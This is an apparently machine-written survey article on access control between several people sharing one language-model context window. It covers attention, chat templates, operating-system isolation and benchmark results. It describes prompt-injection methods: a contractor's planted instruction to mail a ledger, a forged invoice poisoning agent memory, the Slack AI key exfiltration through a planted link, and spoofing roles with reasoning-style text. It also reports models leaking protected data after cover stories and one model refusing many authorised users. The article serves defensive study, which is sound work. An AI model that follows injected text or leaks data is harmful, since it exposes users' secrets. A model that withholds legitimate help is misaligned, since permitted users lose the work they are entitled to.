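# Isolation and access control between principals sharing one language model context window

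## Principals, context windows and process isolation

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Assistants that run on such models can also call other software to send an email or change a record. Most assistants serve one person at a time, but companies also place a single assistant in a team channel or shared workflow, where it works from the text of several people and organisations at once. Those people seldom have the same permissions. For example, only some of them may be allowed to see the accounts, and the person who requests a payment is often not allowed to approve it.

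In computer security, a principal is a party with its own rights. Saltzer and Schroeder, in their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describe the principal as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". For an assistant, the principals are the people, organisations or other agents with their own rights and interests whose text can reach the model. They have two kinds of rights. Authority is the right to have the assistant follow an instruction or carry out an action. Visibility is the right to learn information, directly or through the model's output. In ordinary work, a principal may have one without the other. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of airline reservation agents who may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names they can supply, but may not print the passenger list. These agents have the authority to change a passenger's record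 but no right to find it by browsing.

A model's context window is the sequence of text it reads when it produces its next output. The context is shared when the window holds text from several principals or the model uses it to produce output for several. An operating system handles a similar problem by dividing a computer's memory among programs that have no reason to trust one another. Whether a context window can be divided by principal in the same way is an open engineering question.

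### Three principals in one channel

A small example makes the question concrete. A finance lead, an engineer and an outside contractor share one assistant in a project channel. Their permissions are these (a build is a run of the software that compiles and tests the project's code):

| Principal | Read the ledger | Update records | Send mail outside | Run builds | Comment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
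| Finance lead | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Engineer | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Contractor | no | no | no | no | yes |

The assistant's context window holds three items. The first is the project's profit margin, 22 per cent, which only the finance lead may see. The assistant looked it up in the ledger when the finance lead asked about it privately. The second is the engineer's request to move a delivery date in the project record and start a build. The third is a long document by the contractor, which the assistant has to summarise for the channel. All three people can read whatever the assistant posts there.

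The summary might reveal that the margin leaves room for a discount. Or the contractor's document might contain an instruction to send the ledger to an outside address, and the assistant might follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which text in the model's input makes it follow instructions that the text's author had no authority to give. Even without malicious intent, the contractor could cause the assistant to change the project record by writing "change the delivery date to 1 March" in a specification.

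No ranking of the three from most to least trusted reproduces the permissions in the table, because the engineer may run builds and the finance lead may not. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made the same distinction when designing Muses-Bench, a set of tests for assistants that serve several users. They give each simulated user an authority level from 1 to 10 to decide whose instruction takes priority in a conflict. Access to a protected record depends instead on a list of authorised users attached to that record.

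### Tokens and attention

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The context window is a sequence of these numbers. The model turns each number into a vector (a list of numbers it can do arithmetic on) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

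Nearly all current models are transformers, and in a transformer the positions exchange information through an operation called attention. At each layer the model computes three vectors for every position *i*: a query *q*<sub>i</sub>, a key *k*<sub>i</sub> and a value *v*<sub>i</sub>. It compares the query at position *i* with the key at each position *j* by taking their dot product, divides by the square root of the vectors' length *d*, and converts the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one:

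weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*<sub>i</sub> · *k*<sub>j</sub> / √*d*) / Σ<sub>m ≤ i</sub> exp(*q*<sub>i</sub> · *k*<sub>m</sub> / √*d*)

The output at position *i* is the average of the values *v*<sub>j</sub>, weighted in this way. In models that generate text, an attention mask, a rule about which positions may read which others, limits *j* to position *i* and everything before it. The formula has no term for who wrote token *j*.

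After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, usually by a random draw, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A 300-token reply takes 300 steps, and the whole window up to that point is available at each step.

### Chat templates

People who use an assistant see separate messages, and so do application developers, because the programming interface accepts a list of messages, each with a role. The system role holds the operator's standing instructions, the user role holds what the person typed, and the assistant role holds the model's earlier replies. Many interfaces add a tool role for output from other software, such as a page from a search engine or a row from a database.

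A formatting rule called the chat template joins the list of messages into one piece of text before the model receives it. The template places each message, starting with the system text, between a marker that opens that role's turn and a marker that closes it. It ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The tokeniser converts the text into a single sequence, in which a few marker tokens among thousands of others indicate the roles. The model learns during training to respond differently to text that follows different markers.

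Yang and colleagues compare three ways for a template to represent the people in a conversation.

| Template | Roles in the sequence | Where a second user's text goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single user | system, user, assistant | Nowhere: the format has one user |
| Several users, serialised | system, user, assistant | Into the same user message, with each person's name written in front of their text |
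| Several users, native | system, user A, user B, assistant | Into a role of its own |

The interfaces they tested use the serialised form and had no separate roles for different end users, so the researchers wrote the names into the text. They tried three styles: a phrase with "says", a name followed by a colon, and XML tags. In the project channel, the engineer's request and the contractor's comments would both arrive under the user role, and only the words "engineer" and "contractor" would show who wrote what.

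Yang and colleagues trace this format to training. The example conversations used to teach models to follow instructions normally contain one user, and later training on human preferences typically reduces them to a single score, as if one person were judging. Some providers have added a developer role, which separates the company that built the application from its users but does not distinguish between users. The researchers found that models often mishandle conflicts and leak information under the serialised form. However, the native template in their comparison is only a schema, which they could not test, so this finding does not show how much native roles would help.

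### How an operating system separates programs

Time-sharing computers raised the same difficulty decades earlier. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported to the US Air Force on machines whose users held different security clearances. The Air Force could run separate computers for separate applications or clear every user for the most secret material on the machine. Both were expensive, and Anderson's panel thought secure sharing might cut the cost of running its classified systems by 20 to 40 per cent. The panel worried more about a legitimate user writing a program to take over the machine than about outsiders. Hired expert teams had tried to break into the systems of the day, and the panel knew of no attempt that had failed. It also doubted that anyone could add security to a finished system.

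Operating systems answer part of this with address spaces. *The Abstraction*, a textbook chapter by Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2020), describes a machine with 512 kilobytes of memory shared by three processes, or running programs. Each process behaves as if it had a private memory that starts at address 0. When process A reads from address 0, the hardware and the operating system translate that virtual address into a physical one, in this case 320 kilobytes into the real memory. When process B reads from its own address 0, it reaches a different place. The University of Washington's *Lecture* on virtual memory explains that a process cannot name a location that belongs privately to another process. The process cannot even request that location, since every address it can write leads into its own address space or nowhere.

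In the simplest version of process isolation that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, a processor register holds two numbers, a base and a bound, which mark out the stretch of memory that the current program may use. Hardware checks every memory reference against that stretch. A program that could change the register could give itself access to other memory, so the processor allows changes only when a single privileged bit is on. Only the supervisor, which today's systems call the kernel, runs with the bit on. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only through an instruction that also transfers control to the supervisor at a fixed entry point.

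That instruction is the basis of the system call, which a program uses to have the kernel open a file, send data over a network or do anything else that reaches beyond the program's own memory. The fixed entry points matter because, as Harvard's *Kernel 2* explains, a process that could jump to any address in privileged code could choose an unexpected one and raise its own privileges.

System calls also give the kernel a place to check permissions. *Access Control Fundamentals*, another textbook chapter, describes the check as a decision about whether a subject (a user or process) may perform an operation (such as reading or writing) on an object (such as a file). A component called the reference monitor enforces the decision. It has to run on every access, resist tampering by the programs it controls, and be open enough to inspection that people can check whether it works. To decide, it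 can consult an access control list, which names the principals who may use a given object. The main alternative is a capability, an unforgeable ticket that the program presents with its request.

Suppose the engineer in the example runs an ordinary program that makes a system call to open the ledger file. The kernel started the process, so it already has a record of which process is running and on whose behalf. It looks up the ledger's list, finds only the finance lead there, and returns an error. Neither the wording of the request nor any information the program supplies about its user affects the result.

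Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check the principal's rights on every access to every object. They conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should be wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the principal's rights may have changed since.

The protection has limits. An access control list determines who may open a file but does not control what the reader does with the contents. Saltzer and Schroeder mention one system of their time, ADEPT, that also tracked the classification of every input used to create a file and labelled the output with the highest one. They found such systems rare and their mechanisms incomplete. They also warn that any mechanism several users share is a possible path for information between them. For example, when programs share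 memory hardware, one can sometimes learn about another by timing its own memory accesses. According to the University of Virginia's notes on virtual memory, this timing could leak for decades before anyone recognised it as information that needed protection.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, argues that designers of assistants should treat the model the way an operating system treats a process, as a component that may misbehave. A reference monitor outside the model would check each file access, command and network message before it takes effect. The paper concedes that the analogy is weaker inside the model, where trusted and untrusted text form one stream of tokens.

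### Confidentiality, integrity and non-interference

Judging an isolation scheme requires stating what it should guarantee. Saltzer and Schroeder sort violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of information, and unauthorised denial of use, such as crashing the machine. They note that the intruder may well be a legitimate user. Later writers use "confidentiality" for protection against unauthorised release and "integrity" for protection against unauthorised modification. For an assistant, confidentiality means that information does not reach those without a right to it. Integrity needs a slightly wider sense than in 1975, when the concern was changes to stored data. Here it means that those without authority do not steer the result, whether that is a changed record, an email or the content of a reply.

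Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave both ideas a mathematical form. They model a system as a machine with a set of users, a set of commands and a set of states. Each command moves the machine from one state to the next, and an output function determines what each user sees in each state. Let *w* be any history of commands, with a record of who issued each one, and let out(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after it. Let purge<sub>G</sub>(*w*) be the same history after someone deletes every command issued by the users in group *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with a group *H* if, for every history *w* and every user *u* in *H*,

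out(*w*, *u*) = out(purge<sub>G</sub>(*w*), *u*).

Group *G* does not interfere with group *H* if members of *H* see exactly what they would have seen had *G* never issued a command. Changing *G*'s commands therefore cannot change what *H* sees, because two histories that differ only in those commands become identical once the commands are deleted. A narrower form of this definition, called non-interference, deletes only some of *G*'s commands, so a policy can restrict some of a user's actions without restricting the rest.

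In the project channel, confidentiality of the margin means that the finance lead's ledger lookup does not interfere with the engineer or the contractor. The lookup can interfere even if the figure 22 never appears in a reply. If the assistant recommends a discount only because the margin is in its window, the lookup has changed what the engineer sees. Integrity uses the same definition, but requires that the contractor not interfere with the mail server. The mail server can be the observer because Goguen and Meseguer allow a process to count as a user.

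In Goguen and Meseguer's terms, complete isolation means that nothing flows into or out of any user's compartment. The channel cannot work that way, because the contractor's document should change the summary that the finance lead reads, and the engineer's request should change the delivery date. A useful policy is therefore a set of separate non-interference statements, which is how Goguen and Meseguer define a security policy. Their definition does not assume that influence passes along a chain. A policy can let the contractor influence what the finance lead reads, and let the finance lead send mail, yet forbid the contractor's text from affecting the mail through the assistant. Statements can also depend on what has happened so far, which allows for declassification, the controlled release of confidential information for a stated purpose, as when the finance lead approves sharing a rounded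 margin. Endorsement, the counterpart for integrity, accepts untrusted information for a stated purpose, as when she approves a correction that the contractor proposed.

The original definition assumes a deterministic machine, but an assistant usually draws its tokens at random and may answer the same question differently twice. The natural way to test whether the contractor's text made a difference is therefore to compare output probabilities or hold the random draws fixed. The definition also leaves out authentication and inference, as Goguen and Meseguer say. If the engineer is allowed to see both the contract price and the total cost, she can work out the margin by division, and no statement about the ledger lookup will prevent that.

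## Why a shared context has no internal boundaries by default

In the project channel, the profit margin, the engineer's request and the contractor's document reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Every token of the reply can depend on every earlier token, and the computation uses only the tokens and their order, not who wrote them. Two windows with the same tokens in the same order therefore give the same probabilities for every possible reply, even if different people wrote the text. But permission depends on who wrote it. The finance lead is allowed to have the assistant send mail outside the company, and the contractor is not. If the finance lead wrote the request in one window and the contractor wrote it in the other, no fixed rule that uses only the tokens and their order can decide correctly in both.

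### Two identical windows

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) states this formally. According to its Proposition 1, a deterministic defence that uses only model-level information and the user's request cannot guarantee that it never admits an unauthorised action. A defence here is a rule that admits or refuses each action the model proposes. Model-level information is whatever the model represents or produces, such as its token probabilities, internal states, refusals and judgements about whether a passage is an instruction. System-level information exists outside the model and includes the principals' identities, the record of who wrote each document and the organisation's permissions. The proposition assumes the worst case, in which the model may propose any action.

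For the proof, suppose the finance lead asks the assistant to deal with the open items in a project file, and one item reads "Email the March ledger to the auditors". In one case she wrote that line herself. In the other, the contractor wrote the same line, and company policy does not let him cause mail to leave the company, even to the auditors. Her request and the tokens in the window are identical in both cases, so a deterministic rule based only on them must give the same answer. Allowing the email lets the contractor cause mail to be sent against policy, while refusing it blocks an email the finance lead had every right to send. The right answer depends on who wrote the line, which the file store records but the window does not.

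The proposition as worded is slightly stronger than what this proof shows, because a rule that refuses everything never admits an unauthorised action, as Buckley and Schroeder de Witt observe when they discuss extreme cases. The proof shows that no such rule can block all the unauthorised actions and still allow the authorised ones. A randomised rule has the same problem. If it allows the email with probability *p*, it must use the same *p* in both cases. It therefore wrongly sends the contractor's email with probability *p* and wrongly blocks the finance lead's with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to one.

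The same reasoning applies to visibility. The question "What is our margin?" has the same tokens whether the finance lead or the engineer types it, but only one of them is allowed to see the answer.

A model could often still guess the author correctly, because the contractor's writing would normally differ from the finance lead's in vocabulary or in what it asks for. But an attacker chooses the text and can imitate the finance lead's writing. A filter that looks only at content also flags some legitimate instructions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) points out that a defence which treats every input containing a prompt as an attack will raise false alarms when an authorised user supplied the input for the task at hand.

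### Replies to the argument

Putting the author's name before each passage makes the two windows different, so the proof no longer applies to them. But the name is only as reliable as the process that put it there. If the application pastes the contractor's document into the window after the word "Contractor", he can include a line halfway down that begins "Finance lead:", and the model receives both names as ordinary text. Software can remove or escape such lines and take the real names from its login records, which is the idea behind provenance labels. The window then carries reliable information about authorship, but that information came from outside the model, and the architecture does not force the model to act on it.

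Training might teach a model to respect boundaries between participants. Developers already train models to give text in the system and user roles more authority than text in the tool role, and in principle they could train a role for each participant. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how well current models keep the existing roles apart. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to recover the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied the classifiers to text whose style did not match its tag. The classifiers identified passages that sounded like the model's own reasoning as reasoning even inside user tags, and identified text that sounded like a user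 mainly as user text even inside tool tags. Attacks on agents succeeded more often when this confusion was greater.

The tags had some effect. Most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested ignored ordinary injected commands nearly every time, but they failed far more often when the attacker added a passage in the style of the model's own reasoning. These results show that a model can mostly respect roles without those roles being a boundary. They cover only models trained by present methods, and other training methods might do better.

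A developer can also change the computation by using an attention mask that stops some positions from attending to others. Some output tokens then cannot depend on some inputs, so the first step of the argument no longer holds. The developer still needs a record of who wrote which tokens, and the mask cannot block text that the reply has to use.

The remaining option is to move permission decisions outside the model. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) does this with ordinary software around the model and leaves the model to generate language. Fan and colleagues tested the system with four models on Muses-Bench, where simulated users try to get protected information through false claims of authorisation and similar tricks. They report that it preserved privacy in all the access-control attacks. It also scored 0.28 to 0.39 higher than the standard baseline on utility, which measures how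 well the assistant still serves users who have permission. They call the resulting permission boundaries unbreakable, but a benchmark can't establish that because it covers only the attacks it contains.

However, software outside the model cannot choose the right action from people and permissions alone, as Buckley and Schroeder de Witt show in a second proposition. Two tasks may involve the same people and permissions, with actions *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> both authorised, yet only *a*<sub>1</sub> completes the first task and only *a*<sub>2</sub> completes the second. The model or the user's stated goal must therefore determine the action, and the outside rule then determines whether it is allowed. In their system, an action is allowed only if everyone who influenced it has permission for it.

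The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also favours controls outside the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never runs the data as a command. David C argues that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix, because a model does not distinguish instructions from data and only predicts the next token. He advises developers to use deterministic safeguards to limit what the system can do, and to consider whether a language model suits the task if they cannot tolerate the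 remaining risk.

That is an expert's tentative judgement, not a proof of impossibility. In line with it, the agency has since warned organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported the warning, which the agency gave in interim guidance of 20 August 2026.

### People share a context to combine information

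A second argument would hold even if someone invented a perfect way to divide the window. A shared context is worth having only if some output depends on what several people wrote. If each person's replies depended only on that person's own text, as complete isolation in Goguen and Meseguer's sense would require, the company could give each person a separate conversation with the assistant and no one would notice a difference.

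Scheduling a meeting, one of the tests in Muses-Bench, is a good example. In Yang and colleagues' version, one user asks for a meeting and the others reply with the times they are free. The assistant has to track who has answered, ask those who have not, and propose a time that suits everyone who must attend. The proposed time depends on all their calendars, so anyone who sees it learns that the others are free at that hour.

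Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give a more abstract case in which person A may read document *d*<sub>A</sub> and perform action *a*<sub>1</sub>, person B may read *d*<sub>B</sub> and perform *a*<sub>2</sub>, and neither may perform the other's action. If the assistant reads both documents first, the paper's rule blocks both actions, because it then attributes each action to both people, one of whom lacks permission for it. If the assistant reads *d*<sub>A</sub>, performs *a*<sub>1</sub>, and only then reads *d*<sub>B</sub> and performs *a*<sub>2</sub>, the rule allows both actions, as long as neither needs the other person's document. If a single action needs both documents, no ordering avoids the block.

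This argument rules out only a complete partition. A meeting scheduler needs to know when people are free, but not that one of them has a hospital appointment. Most real tasks allow this kind of partial separation, in which only some information passes between people.

### Comparison with an operating system

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares operating systems, part by part, with open-source agents that run on the user's own machine and can install new skills. It maps the model to an untrusted user, the software that runs the model to the kernel, tools to system calls, and the context to memory. The mapping works much better for some parts than for others.

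| Operating system | Assistant with a shared context | Does the protection carry over? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page tables translate each process's addresses, so a process cannot name another's private memory | Each position can read every earlier position | No, unless a developer changes the attention mask |
| The processor has a privileged mode that ordinary programs cannot switch on for themselves | System instructions are tokens in the same sequence as everything else | Not inside the window; software outside it can hold privileges that the model lacks |
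| System calls enter the kernel at fixed points, where it checks permissions | Surrounding software receives and runs the model's tool calls | Largely, if every tool call passes a check |
| Processes communicate through explicit channels such as pipes and files | Messages and tool results all go into one window | Only between separate contexts |

Page tables, which the kernel uses to translate each process's memory addresses, have the weakest counterpart in a context window. *ClawMMU* (2026) observes that an operating system can enforce them without reading the contents of memory to decide what a program may do, whereas a model's behaviour comes from the contents of its context. In the paper's example, an agent summarises a forged invoice, including an instruction to use a certain bank account for all future payments, and saves the summary in its long-term memory. Weeks later the agent reads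 the summary and pays the attacker. By then the text may have been summarised several times and look like the agent's own notes. *ClawMMU* proposes labels that stay attached to each stored item, so that software can check its origin when the agent uses it.

System calls carry over best because a tool call has a name and arguments that ordinary software can inspect before the call runs. Even so, all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) fell short, because they enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. A malicious skill could also replace a trusted tool with its own version, much as an attacker might tamper with a kernel's table of system calls.

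When a script runs several programs one after another under an operating system, the programs pass on only what the script sends through a pipe or a file. When an agent calls several tools one after another, however, every result stays in the context, so the output of a faulty or hostile tool can influence all later calls. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate isolation between tool calls in any of the four agents. They believe developers could add it by giving each call a fresh context with only the data it needs and explicit channels for input and output. This would separate context windows from one another but add no boundaries within a window.

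### Where the contrast is overstated

A context window is more like the memory of a single process than a whole computer, and an operating system does not divide that memory either. If the finance lead opens the ledger and the contractor's figures in one spreadsheet program, the kernel checks that she may open both files. The program can then mix their contents freely, and the kernel has no record of which file a given cell came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the same gap for agents, where sandboxing controls whether an agent can reach some data, but controlling its later use requires tracking where information flows. Such tracking is possible in an ordinary program because someone can follow each variable through the code, but a model blends all its inputs at every layer, which leaves no such variables to follow.

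Ordinary programs can also mix up whose authority they are using. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there. Customers who used the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

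Hardy does not blame the code that wrote the output, which was correct until the company gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler had two sources of authority, its own and the customer's, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between them, but some applications soon needed more than two, and files were not the only things with permissions. Hardy concluded that capabilities were the right answer. Instead of a file name, the customer would give the compiler an unforgeable token for the output file, and the compiler would use a separate token of its own for the statistics. A customer who had no right to write to the billing file would have no token for that file to give.

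The assistant in the project channel is in much the same position as the compiler, because it must keep three people's authority apart. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to the assistant, though. The compiler wrote its statistics and debugging output for separate purposes, so a programmer could attach the right ticket to each operation. A model that proposes an email may be drawing on all three people's text at once, and no line of code marks whose wish the email fulfils. David C draws this distinction when he calls language models "inherently confusable". In his view, developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but can only limit the harm from a confused model.

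### The Slack AI flaw of August 2024

Slack AI, a feature of the workplace messaging service Slack, answers questions about a company's messages by searching the user's private channels and the workspace's public channels, including those the user has not joined. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, by the security company PromptArmor, showed how someone could exploit this to obtain a secret from a channel they could not read.

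In the demonstration, a user stored an API key (a password that lets one program use another) in a private channel with no other members. The attacker created a public channel, also with no other members, and posted a message there instructing the model to answer requests for the key with an error message and a "reauthenticate" link that contained the key in its address. When the user later asked Slack AI for the key, the search brought both messages into one context window, and the model followed the attacker's instructions. If the user clicked the link, the browser sent the key to the attacker's server. The attacker did not need to see the private channel or know the key beforehand.

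No one in this sequence read a message they weren't allowed to read. The user had access to the key, and every member of the workspace had access to the public channel. This seems to have caused some confusion when PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. By PromptArmor's account, Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient, because the information in one of the videos came from a public channel, which members could search by design. Slack's reply described the read permissions correctly but did not address how a stranger's message could steer what the assistant did with the user's key.

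The answer also cited only the private channel, although the attacker's message had determined the answer's form. In a second demonstration, Slack AI displayed a phishing link and did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were partly a matter of chance, so an investigator could not have relied on them to trace who had influenced an answer.

Slack (2024) announced on 21 August that it had deployed a patch on 20 August, the day the researchers published. It said the flaw let a malicious person with an account in the same workspace phish users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack did not explain in the announcement what the patch changed, so it is unclear whether it separated the two kinds of message or only blocked the link that carried the key out.

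## Permissions stated in words and left to the model

The simplest way to give the people in the project channel different permissions is to describe those permissions in the system message and rely on the model to respect them. The company would write out its permissions table as sentences, such as "only the finance lead may learn the margin". This takes a few minutes and requires no new software, and a model can apply the rules to situations nobody foresaw. But the contractor's text can influence the model that has to enforce them.

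Permissions stated in words cover authority, meaning whose instructions to follow, and visibility, meaning who may see which facts. The model has to judge authority by comparing the people who gave the instructions, and visibility by matching each private fact with each reader. With *N* readers and *K* private facts there are *N* × *K* pairs, and Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) point out in *MuPPET*, a test of assistants in group chats, that one inappropriate pair is enough for a leak. A ranking of people can settle many disputes about authority but few about visibility, since a chief executive at the top may still have no right to read an employee's medical notes.

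### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by the type of message they appear in. They compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every instruction in kernel mode. In their ranking, system messages come first, then user messages, then the model's own earlier outputs, and finally tool outputs. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, if a developer sets up a car sales assistant, the model should follow a user's request to speak Spanish but not an order to sell a car for one dollar.

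"The Instruction Hierarchy" uses two kinds of training example. When instructions are compatible, it splits a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, places them at different levels of the hierarchy, and trains the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflict, it trains the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. This second target resembles Goguen and Meseguer's non-interference, but nothing in the computation enforces it. Training only brings the model closer to it on the examples and perhaps on similar cases.

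The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and report that defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63 per cent. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) rose by over 30 per cent, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused some harmless requests. Protecting the system message restricts visibility, but between roles. Wallace and colleagues describe products with up to three parties: the company that built the application, its main user, and outsiders whose text arrives through tools. They do not describe products with two users who have different rights.

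Later work has made such rankings longer and more common. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level ranking and reports that earlier published recipes stopped at three or four. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that models now learn the ranking even from ordinary training data, because in recorded conversations the model mostly obeyed the text in privileged roles. The paper treats this as a reason to be careful with role labels, since an attacker who gets text into a role the model has learned to trust gains that trust too.

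### Two users at the same level

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. The version of 27 October 2025 has five levels. Root rules come from the document itself, and nobody can override them. Below them, in order, are system rules from OpenAI, instructions from developers, instructions from users, and default guidelines that context can override. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some.

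All end users share one level. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the one in the later message replaces the earlier one. That suits a single person who has changed their mind. But suppose that in the project channel the engineer asks for delivery on 15 March and the contractor then posts "make it 1 March". If the application sends these as two user messages, the contractor's date replaces the engineer's under these rules, although the contractor has no right to change it. If the application joins both texts into one user message, as the interfaces tested in Muses-Bench required, the later-message rule does not apply because there is no later message.

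In its post *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI names itself, developers and users as sources of instructions.

Adding levels would not solve the problem, because no single ranking reproduces the channel's permissions table.

A developer can fix this within OpenAI's scheme by putting the permissions table in a developer message, which outranks user messages, and having the model apply it to named people. The model then has to work out from the text who wrote each request, look up that person's rights and apply them, all within the same computation that produces the reply. OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. How reliably models follow such a table has to be measured.

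### What Muses-Bench measures

Muses-Bench, whose message formats and authority levels came up earlier, is the broadest published test of this approach among those discussed here. Yang and colleagues first state the problem mathematically. Each user *i* has a role and authority level *p*<sub>i</sub>, a private context *C*<sub>i</sub> and a utility function *U*<sub>i</sub>, which measures how well an action serves that user. The assistant should choose the action *a* that achieves

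max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> *U*<sub>i</sub>(*a*; *C*<sub>i</sub>, *p*<sub>i</sub>), where *a* must lie in *F*(*C*<sup>share</sup>, Π).

The weights *w*<sub>i</sub> set how much each user's interests count. The policy Π and the shared context *C*<sup>share</sup> determine *F*, the set of permitted actions. *F* excludes any action that follows a junior person's request over a conflicting one from someone senior, or that reveals private information to someone without a right to it. Authority and visibility are therefore hard limits, and the assistant may trade off users' interests only within them. Yang and colleagues fix the weights and limits in advance, so they test whether a model complies with a stated policy, not whether it can work out a fair one.

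They use three scenarios:

- In the instruction scenario, 2 to 10 people give orders at once. A chief executive may halt a project while an engineer asks to continue it and blog about it. One set of 304 cases asks the model which orders to accept, and another of 1,298 asks it to carry them out.
- In the access scenario, the model guards a restricted resource, such as a salary database. The prompt contains the resource and the names of the authorised users. The researchers ran 216 cases under four conditions: no attack, false claims of authorisation, pressure, and role-playing.
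- In the meeting scenario, the model finds a time for a group. In 108 cases everyone states their availability at the start, and in another 108 the model has to ask for some of it.

The researchers measure accepted orders with an F<sub>1</sub> score, 2|*A* ∩ *V*| / (|*A*| + |*V*|), where *A* is the set the model accepted and *V* the set it should have accepted. The score falls when the model accepts a bad order or rejects a good one. For access, the privacy score is the share of unauthorised users to whom the model leaked nothing, and the utility score is the share of authorised users who received what they asked for. A model that refused everybody would score 100 on privacy and 0 on utility.

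Yang and colleagues tested 26 models. The table gives six of them, with all scores out of 100.

| Model | Choosing orders (F<sub>1</sub>) | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
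| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked information, but it failed to help about four in ten authorised users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest utility score of all 26 models and the lowest privacy score. Either score alone would be a misleading measure of these models. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored above 90 on both privacy and utility, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

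Several models leaked more as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 on privacy in the first round of conversation and 91.1 in the tenth. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 98.6 to 77.8 between its first and last reply, and by the end it had leaked to at least one unauthorised person in 36 per cent of conversations. GPT-5.2's score did not fall. In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku told an unauthorised user that direct access to a vault was forbidden. After the user gave a cover story, it gave them the session ID that the rule was supposed to protect, while still saying that access was forbidden.

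Conflicts between users also reduced the share of instructions that models carried out correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 94.2% when the requests were compatible to 86.8% when they conflicted, Qwen3.5-397B from 92.4% to 82.0%, and GLM-5.3 only from 94.2% to 91.2%. Each model handled all the requests in a single turn, so a long conversation cannot explain the drops.

Coordination was the hardest task even for GLM-5.3, which failed in a fifth of the meetings. In one case, Llama 3 70B announced that a group had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30, although one member had just written that he could not attend then. Models also succeeded less often as groups grew from 2 to 20 people. Most of these errors are not breaches of permission, but a model that loses track of who said what may also lose track of who is allowed to see which information.

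### Clearer wording and outside filters

To test whether the prompts were simply too vague, the researchers added a "policy manifest" to the instruction scenario, which listed each person's identity, role and authority and gave a procedure for resolving conflicts. They also tried an external filter that, before the model ran, removed every request except those from the people with the highest authority. They call this filter an oracle because it relies on knowing the right ranking, which a deployed system might not know. The figures below show accuracy in carrying out conflicting orders before and after each change.

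| Model | With policy manifest | With external filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7 → 68.0 | not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.9 → 81.4 | not reported |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 64.8 |
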